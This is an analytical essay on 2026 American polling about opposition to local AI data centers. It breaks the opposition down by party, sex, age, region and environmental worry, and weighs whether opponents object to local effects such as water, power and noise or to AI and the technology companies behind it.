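Opposition to data centers varies little among the groups in the table, from 68% to 76%, while opposition to nuclear plants ranges from 38% to 67%. The gap is therefore widest among people who have come to accept nuclear power. Most of them are men, and many changed their minds fairly recently. Carlson's *Public Warm to Nuclear Power, Cool to Nearby Plants* reports that 44% of men and 28% of women favored a local nuclear plant in 2005. By 2026, 60% of men and 31% of women did.

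Those shares are nearly identical to the 61% of men and 31% of women who told Gallup that the country should put more emphasis on nuclear power. People's views of nuclear power are closely related to whether they would accept a plant nearby: 71% of those who want more emphasis on it would favor a plant in their area, and 86% of those who want less would oppose one. The same could be true of AI, but the March survey does not include a matching question about whether the country should build more data centers.

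### Why a data center might be less welcome

Gioino suggests that nuclear power has had decades to become normal, whereas data centers went from little known to widespread in a few years. People who live near nuclear plants tend to accept them. In Bisconti's 2022 survey of plant neighbors, 86% would have accepted a small reactor at the nearest site, compared with 70% of the general public in 2026. But some neighbors work at the plant, and people who fear reactors can choose to live elsewhere, so the neighbors' acceptance may be weak evidence of how familiarity affects everyone else.

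The age pattern doesn't fit this explanation well, because people over 55 have had the longest time to get used to nuclear power and are the most opposed to it. Opposition also rose from 1976 to 1986, as the industry got older, because of accidents. Fading memories of those accidents fit the data better than familiarity does, since someone who was 30 in 2026 hadn't been born when Chernobyl exploded. But they don't explain the difference between men and women, who lived through the same events.

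Another possibility is that people mind everyday nuisances more than a remote chance of disaster. A data center hums and brings construction traffic, and Gioino argues that neighbors notice such effects while nuclear power's worst cases feel abstract. People do give different reasons for opposing the two. In Bisconti's survey, opponents of nuclear energy mostly expressed a general sense of danger, followed by concerns about waste, accidents and radiation. In Gallup's April follow-up, opponents of data centers wrote about water, electricity and traffic. But that doesn't show that the everyday reasons weigh more, since the fear of accidents was enough to turn 73% against a local nuclear plant in 1986.

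A November 2025 survey of 1,000 Americans by the political scientist Stephen Ansolabehere provides some indirect evidence for the nuisance explanation. The effect people expected on local quality of life was nearly three times as important to their support for a data center as anything else he measured, according to Salata Institute's *On data centers, local vibes matter more than electricity prices* (2026). He didn't ask about nuclear plants, but he did ask about a petrochemical facility, which also carries a risk of accidents. It scored 0.37 on a scale from 0 (strong opposition) to 1 (strong support), well below the data center's 0.51. So people don't generally prefer a hazardous plant to a data center, and the nuclear plant's advantage in Gallup's poll may be specific to nuclear power.

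It probably helps nuclear plants that they supply electricity, while data centers use it. Support for nuclear energy tends to rise when people worry about energy. Gallup points out that the majority against nuclear energy in 2016 came when gas prices were fairly low. In Bisconti's survey, 44% of those who called energy a very serious problem strongly favored nuclear energy, compared with 20% of everyone else. The same worry seems to raise opposition to data centers slightly. Gallup found that 73% of people worried about the availability and affordability of energy opposed a data center nearby, compared with 65% of those who weren't worried.

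Gallup's two questions aren't enough to distinguish this explanation from a simple dislike of AI, because they differ in both the facility and its purpose. Gallup also didn't ask about a nuclear plant built to run a data center, although it noted in 2025 that Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon had pledged support for a large expansion of nuclear power as their energy needs grew. Randomized experiments are better suited to finding out why people object, and the University of Virginia's *Data Center Opinion Monitor* describes one that compared data centers with nuclear plants, warehouses and landfills.

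## Who opposes: party, sex, region and environmental worry

Most people in every major group Gallup reported on oppose an AI data center in their area. The table gives total and strong opposition for each group, based on Gallup's published results. The last column is the share who worry a great deal about the environmental impact of AI data centers.

| Group | Total opposition | Strong opposition | Worry a great deal |
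|---|---|---|---|
| Democrats | 75% | 56% | 56% |
| Independents | 74% | 48% | 51% |
| Republicans | 63% | 39% | 27% |
| Women | 76% | 55% | 50% |
| Men | 68% | 43% | 43% |
| Ages 18–34 | 74% | 49% | 52% |
| Ages 35–54 | 73% | 51% | 47% |
| Ages 55 and over | 69% | 47% | 43% |
| White adults | 73% | 52% | 46% |
| Non-white adults | 69% | 42% | 48% |
| College graduates | 72% | 50% | 47% |
| Some college | 72% | 54% | 52% |
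| High school or less | 70% | 43% | 41% |
| Income under $50,000 | 71% | 46% | 48% |
| $50,000 to $100,000 | 74% | 54% | 54% |
| $100,000 or more | 67% | 44% | 37% |

Opponents therefore look a lot like the country as a whole. If each party group makes up about a third of adults, Republicans are 30% of all opponents and 27% of strong opponents.

### Party

Total opposition is 12 points higher among Democrats than among Republicans, and strong opposition is 17 points higher. Independents are about as likely as Democrats to be opposed, but their rate of strong opposition is halfway between the rates for the two parties.

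Gallup hasn't published the number of people in each party group, so this estimate of the margin of error assumes 300 in each. Adjusting for weighting, as with the full sample, reduces each group's effective size to about 180. The margin of error for the gap between two separate groups of that size is 1.96 × √(p₁(1 − p₁)/180 + p₂(1 − p₂)/180), where p₁ and p₂ are the two groups' shares.

- For strong opposition (56% and 39%), the margin is about 10 points, so the true gap is probably between 7 and 27 points.
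- For total opposition (75% and 63%), it is about 9.5 points, so the true gap is probably between 2.5 and 21.5 points.

The gap in strong opposition is clear, but the gap in total opposition is only just statistically significant. With 200 people per group, it would be barely distinguishable from zero.

So the parties mostly agree on which side they are on and differ in how strongly they feel. One likely reason is that a data center's neighbors would hear the same noise and pay the same electric rates whatever their party, which gives both parties grounds to object. Democrats have additional grounds. They are twice as likely as Republicans to worry a great deal about the environmental impact, and many of them dislike what President Trump supports. In a POLITICO poll from early 2026, 49% of people who had supported Kamala Harris backed building more data centers in the US, but only 28% backed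 a push by Trump to develop AI models by building them, according to E&E News' *What do people know about data centers*. (The second question also brought in AI, so Trump's name may not account for the whole drop.)

Republicans have more reasons to hesitate, because Trump vocally supports data centers and Republicans are more likely than Democrats to see benefits in them. People who see reasons on both sides often choose "somewhat oppose," which 24% of Republicans and 19% of Democrats chose. But that 5-point difference is well within the margin of error, so the March survey alone can't establish that the parties are further apart on strong opposition than on total opposition.

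Environmental worry can't explain all of the strong opposition among Republicans. Of Republicans, 39% are strongly opposed and only 27% worry a great deal about the environmental impact, so at least 12%, or nearly a third of the party's strong opponents, are strongly opposed without worrying that much.

### Sex, age, race, education and income

Among women, 76% are opposed and 55% strongly opposed, compared with 68% and 43% of men. With about 500 people in each group, the margins of error on these gaps are 7 points for total opposition and 8 for strong opposition, so here too the gap in strong opposition is the safer finding. A May poll by the Rainey Center, a policy group that wants data centers built with binding commitments to the community, found a similar split, with 39% of men and 20% of women viewing data centers favorably. The gap between women and men is still much smaller on data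 centers than on nuclear plants.

Gallup found no meaningful differences in total opposition by age, race, education or income. Strong opposition varies more, with a 10-point gap between white and non-white adults and an 11-point gap between people with some college and those who never attended. These gaps may be real, but a table with this many groups will usually contain a few sizable gaps by chance. The middle-income group is the most opposed, so opposition doesn't steadily rise or fall with income.

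Opposition may vary more with age than Gallup's figures show. In a survey from June and July, the Annenberg Public Policy Center found 70% opposition among adults under 30 and 57% among those 65 and older. Gallup also found more opposition among younger adults, but it used broader age groups. Its youngest group includes people up to 34 and its oldest starts at 55, which would hide some of the difference between the youngest and oldest adults. The pattern is unusual because young adults tend to be the most receptive to new technology.

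### Region

Gallup found total opposition of 76% in the Midwest, 75% in the South, 68% in the East and 63% in the West. If the sample matched each region's share of the population, the 13-point gap between the Midwest and the West has a margin of error of about 11 points, so it is only just larger than chance would usually produce. The evidence for a real difference is weaker than that suggests, because this is the widest of the six gaps between regions, and chance is more likely to produce a gap this large somewhere among six comparisons than in a single one.

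People in the South and Midwest may be more opposed because they have heard about proposals near them. According to Pew Research Center, the move of data centers to rural sites is particularly strong in those regions. Party differences alone would produce the opposite pattern, since Republicans are less opposed and are more common there than on the coasts.

Gallup found no meaningful difference in opposition between rural and city residents. If nearby proposals explained the regional gap, rural residents might also be more opposed. Pogorelec (2026), in *Americans' views on data centers have turned more negative*, reports that half of rural residents told Pew that summer that data centers were mostly bad for the environment, up from 32% in January. She calls the change especially notable, but it's only slightly larger than the 15-point rise among all adults.

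### Environmental worry

The widest gap Gallup reported is between adults who worry about the quality of the environment and those who don't. Of those who worry, 78% oppose a local data center, compared with 52% of those who don't. That 26-point gap is more than twice the one between Democrats and Republicans.

Gallup's article doesn't give the sizes of the two groups, but the percentages imply rough sizes. Opposition of 78% in the worried group and 52% in the unworried group averages to 71% only if the worried group contains about three quarters of adults. The unworried group would then have about 270 people, and its 52% would have a margin of error of about 8 points. The 26-point gap between the groups has a margin of about 9 points, so it is far too large to be chance.

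Even people who aren't worried about the environment lean against a local data center. If about 3% of them had no opinion, as in the full sample, then about 45% were in favor. The margin of error is 8 points, so the poll can't show whether a majority of them is opposed, but they support data centers less than one might expect if the issue were mainly environmental.

Based on these figures, environmental worry could account for at most roughly a quarter of the opposition. If everyone opposed data centers at the same rate as people who aren't worried about the environment, total opposition would fall from 71% to 52%. Worry would explain that whole drop of about 19 points only if it were the sole cause of the difference between the two groups. About 14% of all adults, or a fifth of opponents, oppose data centers but aren't worried about the environment.

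Environmental worry may not cause any of the 26-point gap in opposition between more and less worried people. Democrats tend to worry more about the environment and also oppose data centers more, so party probably explains part of the gap. But if only party mattered, every group's opposition would fall between the Republicans' 63% and the Democrats' 75%, and no two groups could be more than 12 points apart. At least 14 of the 26 points must come from something else.

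The link between environmental worry and opposition doesn't seem to come from some people worrying about everything, including whatever a company wants to build near them. If it did, other worries should separate opponents from supporters about as well as environmental worry does. But 73% of people who worry about energy oppose a local data center, compared with 65% of those who don't. If these groups are about the same size as the environmental ones, that 8-point gap has a margin of error of about 9 points and could be chance.

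A third explanation is harder to rule out. Someone who values quiet countryside or distrusts large companies may, for that reason, both worry about the environment and oppose data centers. Easing that person's worry about pollution might not reduce their opposition. Opposition could also cause the worry, if people who dislike a project then adopt the environmental case against it. That is more plausible for worry about AI data centers specifically than for worry about the environment in general, which most people presumably had before they heard of data centers.

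In most of the groups in the table, the share who worry a great deal about AI data centers' environmental impact is within 6 points of the share who are strongly opposed. The exceptions are Republicans and people with incomes of $100,000 or more, among whom the share strongly opposed is more than 6 points higher. As with the national totals, the worried people and the strong opponents may not be the same people. Non-white adults worry slightly more than white adults but are 10 points less likely to be strongly opposed.

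The small gap for energy is surprising, given how many opponents mention electricity. But bills could still matter to them, because Gallup asked about energy in general. Some respondents may have been thinking of gasoline, and someone unworried about the nation's energy supply might still expect a data center to raise their own bill. When Climate Power's *AI Data Center Research Brief* (2026) asked people to pick their main concerns from a list, 62% of liberals, 64% of moderates and 67% of conservatives chose higher utility costs. Climate Power is an advocacy group, and its list stated as fact that data centers drive up costs for nearby families. That probably raised all three numbers, so the similarity between the groups is more informative than the numbers themselves.

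### What each party objects to

Gallup hasn't published its April reasons by party. The best-known comparison comes from Data Center Watch's *$64 billion of data center projects have been blocked or delayed* (2025), which covers May 2024 to March 2025 and draws on local news, petitions, government filings and official statements in 28 states. Its researchers found that Republican officials often objected to tax incentives and strain on the grid, while Democrats tended to focus on environmental impacts and resource use.

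By June 2026, the list of Republican objections had grown. In *Data center hate is snowballing*, Rogelberg (2026) reports that Miquel Vila, the project's lead researcher, mentioned a lack of transparency, property values, utility rates and changes to an area's identity. In South Carolina, where Republicans control the legislature and the governor's office, a Republican-led bill would restrict tax incentives for data centers.

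Data Center Watch also counted politicians who had publicly opposed large projects in their districts, and 55% of them were Republicans. This is good evidence that the opposition is bipartisan, but it doesn't show that Republicans are more opposed. Most big projects are in Republican-leaning states, which have more Republican officials to take a position.

Ordinary opponents seem to differ less by party than officials and activists do. The University of Virginia's *Data Center Opinion Project* (2026) surveyed more than 3,200 adults, asked them to explain their views in their own words, and counted the words opponents used. "Water" and "power" were by far the most common in both parties. "Environment" was also common in both, but much more so among Democrats. The other words on the project's chart were "resources," "nature," "pollution," "noise" and "jobs." Taxes, which Data Center Watch often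 heard about from Republican officials, did not appear on the chart.

One weakness of counting words is that people can mean different things by the same word. A Republican farmer and a Democratic conservationist might both write "water," the farmer thinking of irrigation and the conservationist of a river. "Power" usually means electricity here, but it could also mean the power of technology companies. Still, the count at least suggests that Republicans don't need separate arguments to oppose a data center. Teirstein and Yoder report that conservative residents of Box Elder County, Utah, where Trump won nearly 80% of the vote, are fighting a 40,000-acre project over its tax breaks and its effect on the shrinking Great Salt Lake.

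Opposition doesn't closely follow ideology either. Teirstein and Yoder cite survey data in which 53% of conservative Republicans opposed a data center in their area, compared with 44% of moderate Republicans. On most environmental issues, the moderates would be closer to Democrats. Anthony Leiserowitz, director of Yale's program on climate change communication, told them he wasn't sure he had ever seen such a chart. The 9-point gap could easily be chance, but it fits Vila's account that many Republicans object to secrecy and to the loss of an area's character.

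### Did the party gap widen during 2026?

Other 2026 polls also found Democrats more opposed than Republicans. The POLITICO poll compared people by their 2024 vote, and Pew asked people whether they would be uncomfortable with a new data center in their area. Change Research's figures, from *Opposition to Data Centers Has Grown Sharply Since 2025* (2026), are ranges. The POLITICO figures come from the Washington Examiner's *Democrats lead opposition to data centers* (2026), and Pew's come from Pogorelec.

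| Poll | Interviews in 2026 | Democrats | Republicans | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gallup | March | 75% | 63% | 12 points |
| Change Research | April | 73–76% | 53–55% | 18–23 points |
| Annenberg | June–July | 69% | 54% | 15 points |
| POLITICO | July | 53% (Harris voters) | 33% (Trump voters) | 20 points |
| Pew | July–August | 68% | 54% | 14 points |

The gap doesn't grow steadily down the table, but the pollsters asked different questions, so the table doesn't show whether the gap changed. Comparing one pollster's results over time is a better test.

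Democrats and Republicans differ more over AI's environmental impact than they did in 2025. That year, 49% of Democrats and 36% of Republicans were highly concerned, a gap of 13 points, according to Geman. By July 2026, the shares were about two thirds of Democrats and 4 in 10 Republicans, according to the AP-NORC poll reported by Ramakrishnan and Sanders (2026) in *One issue where Republicans and Democrats are unified before the midterms*. The gap had roughly doubled, almost entirely because Democrats became more concerned. However, most people in both parties supported limiting the number of new data centers.

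Pew's surveys show a different pattern on quality of life near data centers. In January, 37% of Democrats and 24% of Republicans said data centers were mostly bad for the quality of life of people nearby (Pew Research Center, 2026). By August, the Republican figure had risen 18 points to 42%. *Americans' views of data centers have turned more negative* (Kennedy, 2026) reports that the figure for all adults rose 19 points, from 30% to 49%. Since Pew sorts nearly everyone into one party or the other, the Democratic figure must have risen by about 20 points, to around 56%, which would leave the gap between the parties about the same as in January.

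POLITICO's polls fall somewhere in between. Long and Blaeser (2026), in *Democrats drive voter opposition to data centers, POLITICO Poll finds*, describe opinion as increasingly polarized, with opposition growing much faster among Democrats. Among Harris voters, opposition to a data center within three miles of home rose from 33% in January to 53% in July, according to BTW Media. But support fell by similar amounts in both groups, from 36% to 22% among Harris voters and from 45% to 34% among Trump voters. The gap in support grew from 9 points to 12, which is too small a change to support a strong conclusion.

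Both parties turned against data centers, but Democrats did so faster, which probably widened the party gap somewhat, mainly over the environment.

That could change as candidates take up the issue. Alex Beauchamp of the advocacy group Food and Water Watch told Teirstein and Yoder that the backlash reminds him of the early fight over fracking, a method of extracting gas from rock. He said many Republicans objected to fracking at first, but it slowly became a partisan issue as the gas industry and Republican officials portrayed its opponents as environmentalists who would hurt working-class communities. A similar campaign for data centers would have a harder time persuading Republicans who complain about tax breaks or their own electric bills.

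## The view that people oppose the buildings' local effects

One explanation of the 71% is that opponents' stated reasons are their real ones. They expect a data center to use local water, raise their electric bills and make noise. Masley gave the fullest defense of this view in an August 2026 essay responding to a poll that Embold Research conducted for Heatmap Pro. According to the progressive news site Common Dreams, the poll found that 75% of Americans opposed an AI data center in their area and 61% strongly opposed it.

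Other commentators had explained such numbers as a revolt against big tech, economic growth, low-quality AI content or dangerous AI. Masley noticed that each camp saw its own long-standing complaint in the backlash. He worries about dangerous AI and admits he would have preferred to find that the public was acting on the same fear. So he asked what polls should look like if each explanation were true. He calls the essay more speculative than many of his posts and tells readers that its conclusion suits him, since he often argues that people exaggerate the harm data centers do.

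### The reasons people give

In a July 2026 Fox News poll, voters opposed data centers in their area by a 40-point margin, and the pollsters asked for the "primary reason." Balara (2026), in *Cool your servers! Voters reject data centers*, reports that opponents cited environmental concerns over energy use, water use and pollution. Masley reads these answers as worry about the buildings' immediate effects and mostly not about AI. He also notes that the question misses people whose second reason is AI. Gallup's April follow-up is a useful check because people could give several reasons, and most opponents still didn't mention AI.

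People gave similar reasons before most of the opposition formed. When Change Research asked an open-ended question in March 2025, nearly a third of the substantive answers mentioned energy demand, and people also wrote about fragile grids and water. So opponents probably didn't invent these complaints in 2026 to hide a newer anger at AI.

Pollsters who offer a list of concerns get less informative answers. *Data Center National Polling* (2026), by the AI policy advocacy group ARI, gave 2,202 registered voters a list of six possible effects of data center construction. Between 73% and 77% were concerned about each one, from industrial noise to higher electric bills. People who dislike a project will agree with nearly any complaint about it, so these results hardly show which complaints matter most. Still, deals made without public input worried as many people (77%) as higher bills did, and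 a developer could face that objection even if the data center made no noise and used no water.

Polls separate the concerns better when they make people choose one. Issues & Insights (2026) reports a poll from late July that asked which of six impacts would concern people most if a large data center were built near their community. Higher electricity costs came first with 37%, followed by greater demand on the grid with 21%, so more than half chose an electricity concern.

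Masley originally cited what looked like much stronger evidence, a survey in which support for a data center seemed to jump by 31 points when voters learned that it would recycle the same water for 10 years. A jump that large would have made it hard to argue that complaints about water were a cover for something else. But a commenter pointed out that 31% was the share of voters who said they had become more supportive. That could include people who went from strongly to somewhat opposed, and people already in favor who now liked the idea even more. Masley retracted the point, since total support might not have changed.

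The main objection to this evidence is that people may give the reasons that are easiest to put into words, and a complaint about water is easier to express than a vague dread of AI. Seb Wride of the polling firm Public First argues in ITIF's *Data centers are Americans' least favored form of development* that the rise in opposition reflects growing concern about AI in general, as well as worries about water and energy. He thinks developers face something other than ordinary resistance to a large building.

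Masley replies that the hidden motives commentators detect nearly always match their own politics. He thinks it is more respectful and more democratic to take what voters say seriously and argue with them where they have the facts wrong. His reply is a good reason to distrust commentators who claim to know what the public really thinks. But it doesn't show that voters' stated reasons are complete, because a commentator who fears AI can still be right that other people fear it too.

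People probably aren't hiding many of their reasons out of embarrassment. Gallup ran its April survey on the web, without an interviewer, and criticizing AI is hardly taboo. It's more plausible that people don't fully know their own motives, and Masley accepts that people often don't understand their own beliefs. Asking more people for their reasons won't solve that, though randomized experiments like the one at the University of Virginia can help. Masley instead uses evidence that doesn't depend on what people say about their own motives.

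### Popular companies, unpopular buildings

Masley argues that if people were fighting data centers to hit back at the companies behind them, about as many people would dislike the companies as dislike the data centers. Opponents would also fight the companies' other buildings.

Neither seems to be true. In the polling he cites, only 5% of Americans strongly disapprove of Google, 7% of Microsoft and 8% of Amazon. Meta does worst, at 22%, but its Facebook still has a net approval of plus 13 points, compared with minus 60 for data centers. Even if everyone who strongly disapproves of Meta also strongly opposed a local data center, they would make up less than half of the 48% who were strongly opposed in Gallup's poll.

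But people can like Amazon's deliveries and still think the technology industry has too much power. Fox News' *Move over Big Brother, voters see Big Tech as greater threat* reports that in June 2026, 52% of voters considered Big Tech a greater threat to the country's future than big government, which 47% chose. Masley distrusts questions about "big" anything, and suspects Americans would say they dislike "big ag" but like farmers. The wording may explain why the 52% figure is high, but not why it rose from 35% in 2019, when the label presumably sounded just as bad. Distrust of the industry has grown, and Masley's company ratings would miss it if people judge the industry separately from its individual companies.

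Masley's evidence about buildings is better. Blocking Amazon's warehouses would be a good way to limit its power over a town, because Amazon needs them for fast delivery. Yet warehouses are among the most popular large buildings in the polling he cites. Masley finds it odd that people angry about a company's influence would welcome the building that brings its services closest to them. It isn't that odd, because plenty of people resent a company they buy from every week, and they may put up with a warehouse because their packages come from it.

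Two comparisons in the same polling are consistent with AI being a motive. A computer chip plant draws 11 points more opposition than a traditional factory, and Masley allows that dislike of AI or big tech might explain the difference. AI data centers are also less popular than traditional ones, though perhaps only because of their size. He says the comparison of buildings leaves him "pretty uncertain," though more skeptical that people are mainly striking back at big tech.

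### Community life and power bills

Ansolabehere's survey, which YouGov conducted for the Salata Institute in November 2025, also found that people prefer warehouses to data centers. On his scale from 0 to 1, e-commerce warehouses scored 0.61, automobile factories 0.57 and the data center 0.51. To find out which expectations went along with support, he also asked people how a large facility nearby would affect quality of life, pollution, electricity prices, economic growth and long-term jobs.

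Most people expected a data center to raise electricity prices (66%) and increase pollution (58%). But nearly two thirds also expected long-term jobs, and almost as many expected economic growth.

People who thought a data center would lower electricity prices were 36 percentage points more likely to support one than people who thought it would raise them. But someone who expects lower prices probably also expects less pollution and a more pleasant town, so the gap reflects several beliefs. When Ansolabehere compared people who differed on prices but had similar expectations about the other four effects, the link between expected prices and support fell by about half. In this analysis, expected quality of life had by far the strongest link with support, and the other four factors mattered about equally.

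This is compatible with the July poll in which electricity costs were the top concern, because the two surveys measured different things. Two thirds of Ansolabehere's respondents expected higher prices, presumably including many who were happy to have a data center anyway. A worry that supporters and opponents share can be very common but have little effect on which side a person takes.

The quality-of-life result is weaker evidence for the local-effects view than it looks. "Quality of life" can cover noise, traffic, jobs, pollution or views, and a question about it is close to a question about whether people want the building at all. Someone who hates AI could easily say that an AI data center would make the town a worse place to live. None of the five effects concerned AI itself, so the survey can't show whether local effects matter more than people's feelings about the technology. It does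 show fairly well that electricity prices explain only part of people's attitudes, and that many people who expected higher bills must also have expected some benefit.

### Why opposition rose so quickly

The institute's near-neutral score for data centers was probably out of date by the time it published these results in April 2026. Masley notes that Heatmap found registered voters evenly split on a data center near them in August 2025. By May 2026, 21% supported one and 71% opposed it. He argues that opinions of AI didn't change nearly enough to explain this shift. The share of Americans who are more concerned than excited about AI has stayed about the same since around ChatGPT's release in late 2022, although concern has risen significantly among young people.

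The clearest test of this view comes from the Annenberg Public Policy Center, which asked about local data centers and AI's effect on the country in the same surveys. Opposition to local data centers rose 12 points in four months, to 61% in June and July 2026, while the share who expected AI to have a negative effect on the country stayed at 39%. So at least 22% of those surveyed, more than a third of the opponents, opposed a local data center without expecting AI to be bad for the country.

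So growing hostility to AI probably didn't cause the rise in opposition to data centers, but an existing dislike of AI could have contributed. A person who disliked AI in 2024 might have had no opinion about data centers until a developer proposed one nearby, and then opposed it partly because of AI. Opposition to data centers would have gone up while that person's view of AI stayed the same.

Masley himself attributes the opposition to news coverage. He argues that from 2023 to 2025, the outlets that ordinary Americans trust repeatedly reported that strange new buildings were using alarming amounts of water and power, and that few of the articles compared those amounts with what the surrounding area used. Social media then spread the most striking numbers. His favorite example is the claim that data centers raised electric bills by 267%. The figure came from a Bloomberg article about wholesale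 prices, and Masley traces it to one point on the New York grid near a nuclear plant that had recently closed. CBS News presented it as an increase in consumers' bills, a mistake that PolitiFact later pointed out. Politicians, including Senator Elizabeth Warren, repeated the error.

Most readers had no reason to check such claims, so the claims came to seem like common knowledge among educated people. When construction sped up and developers arrived in more towns, residents couldn't see why anyone would approve something that seemed so plainly harmful. By then, Masley suggests, a person who said data centers were fine sounded almost like a conspiracy theorist. He thinks AI itself plays a small part, because people's opinions of it are too mixed for them to bother checking the bad things they've heard about the buildings. He adds that joining a popular fight can be fun, which may explain some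 of the most intense reactions.

Most opponents have no data center nearby, which fits this account. In a survey by the advisory firm Milltown Partners, only 8% of opponents said they knew of one near their home, according to Axios' *Data centers become the face of AI backlash* (2026). Fortune's *Data center opposition goes national despite only 8 percent living near one* (2026) reports this as the share who live near one. That share could be higher, since a data center can look like any other warehouse from the road. People fighting a proposed data center might also have answered no. Even so, most opponents must have learned about the effects of data centers from someone else. Kennedy also found that many Americans were still unsure about data centers or unfamiliar with them, even as opinion turned more negative.

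The timing is a problem for Masley's explanation, though. Most of the articles he lists appeared before or during 2025, yet the voters Heatmap surveyed were evenly split in August 2025. If coverage caused the opposition, its effect was long delayed. He can answer that people didn't act on what they had read until the construction boom made data centers a local issue, which is plausible, since local governments were discussing them far more often by early 2026. But he lists headlines without measuring how much coverage people saw or whether those who saw more became more opposed.

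He may also understate the role of AI. In Fox News' June poll, 32% of voters favored a data center in their area, compared with 68% of those who described AI as innovative and 54% of those who used AI at least weekly. Only about 140 voters in the poll described AI as innovative, so the margin of error for that group is around 8 points, but the gap is much larger. People who like AI may worry less about water and noise, or be more willing to accept those effects. Either way, opinions of AI seem to matter to more people than cite AI as a reason.

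### Are the residents right?

Environmental and consumer groups agree with Masley that people oppose data centers because of their local effects, but they think opponents are mostly right about the harm. In June 2026, more than 500 groups from 47 states called for a national moratorium, according to Food & Water Watch's *500+ Groups from 47 States Call for Nationwide AI Data Center Moratorium* (2026). Emily Wurth, Food & Water Watch's organizing director, said that residents were reacting to "the real harms and hazards this industry brings wherever it lands." In its *Comprehensive Report Details Case for Nationwide Moratorium on New Data Centers* (2026), the group blames the industry's use of power and water for already soaring utility bills.

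The Consumer Federation of America (2025) argues that data centers are raising household electricity bills in PJM, the regional power market that includes Virginia, Ohio, Pennsylvania and New Jersey. Demand there has outgrown supply, and the price of reserving power plant capacity has jumped. Analysts attribute most of the new demand to data centers, and utilities pass the higher cost on to households over the following year and beyond.

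Masley thinks residents are sincere but often mistaken. He counts air pollution from Elon Musk's data center in Memphis among the biggest real problems any recent data center has caused, but he considers it an unusually bad case and thinks people are wrong to assume that their own town will have the same problems. *The People Have Spoken* (2026), by the environmental group Food & Water Action, uses Memphis as an example of what the industry does to its neighbors, because Musk's company ran gas turbines there without permits near a mostly Black neighborhood.

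Some press accounts overlook this distinction. TechSpot's *Data center backlash isn't about AI, it's about who pays the bills* (2026) describes Masley as arguing that the concerns are concrete and come from things residents can see, hear or pay for, but his essay attributes much of the backlash to "often goofy interpretations of isolated large numbers."

Food & Water Action says opposition has grown as people have learned more about data centers, while Masley says it has grown as they have heard more misleading claims. Opposition would rise with publicity under either account, so the polls can't settle which is right. The 8% figure can't settle it either, because higher wholesale prices also affect people who live far from any data center. Someone in Ohio who has never seen a data center could correctly blame them for part of their electric bill but wrongly believe that one proposed nearby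 would drain the town's wells.

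## The view that people oppose AI and the companies behind it

Many people who oppose data centers have none nearby. Miquel Vila of Data Center Watch regards them as a new kind of opponent, who sees data centers as the embodiment of AI and thinks blocking them is the way to stop AI. Bove (2026) quotes him in *Tech companies dealing with data center protests locally* as saying, "What they oppose is AI." Brookings' *Data center backlash signals a fight over AI power* (2026) likewise describes the zoning fights as a proxy for anxiety about AI's effect on jobs and daily life.

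Writers who hold some version of this view disagree about whether the public opposes AI, the companies that sell it, or powerful people in general. They also disagree about what would calm the opposition.

### Dislike first, reasons second

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, argued in August 2026 that a data center combines several things people already dislike or distrust: AI, big technology companies, big money, strangers holding people's data, and new construction, especially when it is ugly and brings few jobs. He thinks people start with this dislike, assume there must be a catch, and then adopt whatever local objection is available.

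Masley's most striking evidence is that data centers now have much less support than coal plants. Coal smoke kills people who live near it, so people weighing physical harm should prefer the data center. But few people look up death rates before answering a poll. Someone who has read ten articles about data centers draining wells, and none lately about soot, could prefer the coal plant without having any feelings about AI. The comparison shows that opposition doesn't track actual harm, which Masley also believes.

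Mowshowitz says power lines have almost no downsides yet poll about as badly as coal plants, so he concludes that much of the resistance must be to building anything at all. This supports the construction part of his theory but weakens the AI part, since people evidently reject useful infrastructure even when AI isn't involved. But people don't reject every large building, since warehouses and car factories both did better than data centers in Ansolabehere's survey.

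He also points out that arguments about costs and benefits raise support for data centers by only a few points. He gives two explanations: people don't believe the arguments, and those who do believe them don't care, because their stated objection was never their real one. Only the second implies a hidden motive.

To explain why opposition rose so fast, Mowshowitz cites bandwagon effects and "preference cascades," in which people who privately dislike something say so once they see others doing it. AI also became much more visible, including in the job market, and the construction boom pushed developers into less receptive towns. None of this requires people's opinions of AI to have worsened much, which is consistent with those opinions having moved far less than opinions of data centers did.

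Masley's suspicion that commentators find their own politics in the backlash doesn't fit Mowshowitz very well. Mowshowitz worries that AI could wipe out humanity, and says it pains him that this fear has so far played only a small part in the backlash. He also wants more data centers built in the United States, because he expects that the chips will otherwise go to places like the United Arab Emirates.

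### A revolt against big technology companies

Brian Merchant, a technology journalist and longtime critic of the industry, focuses on the companies. In *With the backlash to data centers, Flock and AI glasses*, Merchant (2026) groups data centers with two other unpopular products: Flock's surveillance cameras and Meta's AI glasses, which can film people without their noticing. He reports that a grand jury refused to indict a man filmed destroying Flock equipment. The "techlash" of the late 2010s, when Congress scolded Facebook over disinformation, seems mild to him compared with the current backlash.

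Two months later, Merchant (2026) said more broadly in *Data centers, AI, and the 2026 elections. Ft. Paris Marx* that data centers have come to represent the failings of the country's economy and its democracy.

But three products can be unpopular in the same year without a single movement behind the opposition. Cameras and camera glasses invade people's privacy directly by filming them, which data centers don't do. Merchant would need evidence that the same people oppose all three, and for similar reasons. The good ratings that Google and Amazon still get also count against his view.

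His better evidence is an analysis he published with the researcher Geoff Holtzman. In it, working-class neighborhoods resisted proposed data centers at about five times the rate of wealthy ones, according to TechRadar's *The working class are rallying to oppose data centers*. Resistance was highest where the median income was below $72,000 and lowest where it was between $133,000 and $250,000. Where working-class neighborhoods resisted, almost a third of projects were canceled or delayed, compared with just over 5% in places without notable pushback.

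This counts against the idea that opponents are comfortable homeowners protecting their scenery. But total opposition in Gallup's poll hardly varied with income, so the fivefold gap must come mostly from something other than opinion. The projects may differ, since developers look for cheap land and a wealthy suburb may get a smaller data center in an existing office park. A higher electric bill also hurts poorer households more, so their resistance fits the local-effects view about as well as Merchant's.

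### Land and permits as leverage

People who resent social media or AI have had few ways to do anything about it. They can delete an app, but there was no public hearing where they could object before ChatGPT was released. In *Some thoughts on the AI data center backlash*, Garimella (2026) argues that data centers changed this because ordinary people control the land, zoning and permits that the big technology companies need. He writes that this is the first time in twenty years they have had such control, and that they are using it.

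This fills a gap in the other two accounts, which don't make clear why people angry about AI in general would attack a building rather than the product. Mowshowitz similarly argues that a data center is a physical thing people can hope to stop. He cites a parallel from 1965, when a proposal for a "National Data Center" caused an outcry that the privacy scholar Arthur Miller thought was really about computers.

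Garimella's argument about leverage explains the zoning fights better than it explains the 71%, because answering "strongly oppose" in a Gallup poll doesn't block a permit. The argument also depends on the companies suddenly needing a great deal of land, since residents have had power over zoning for a century.

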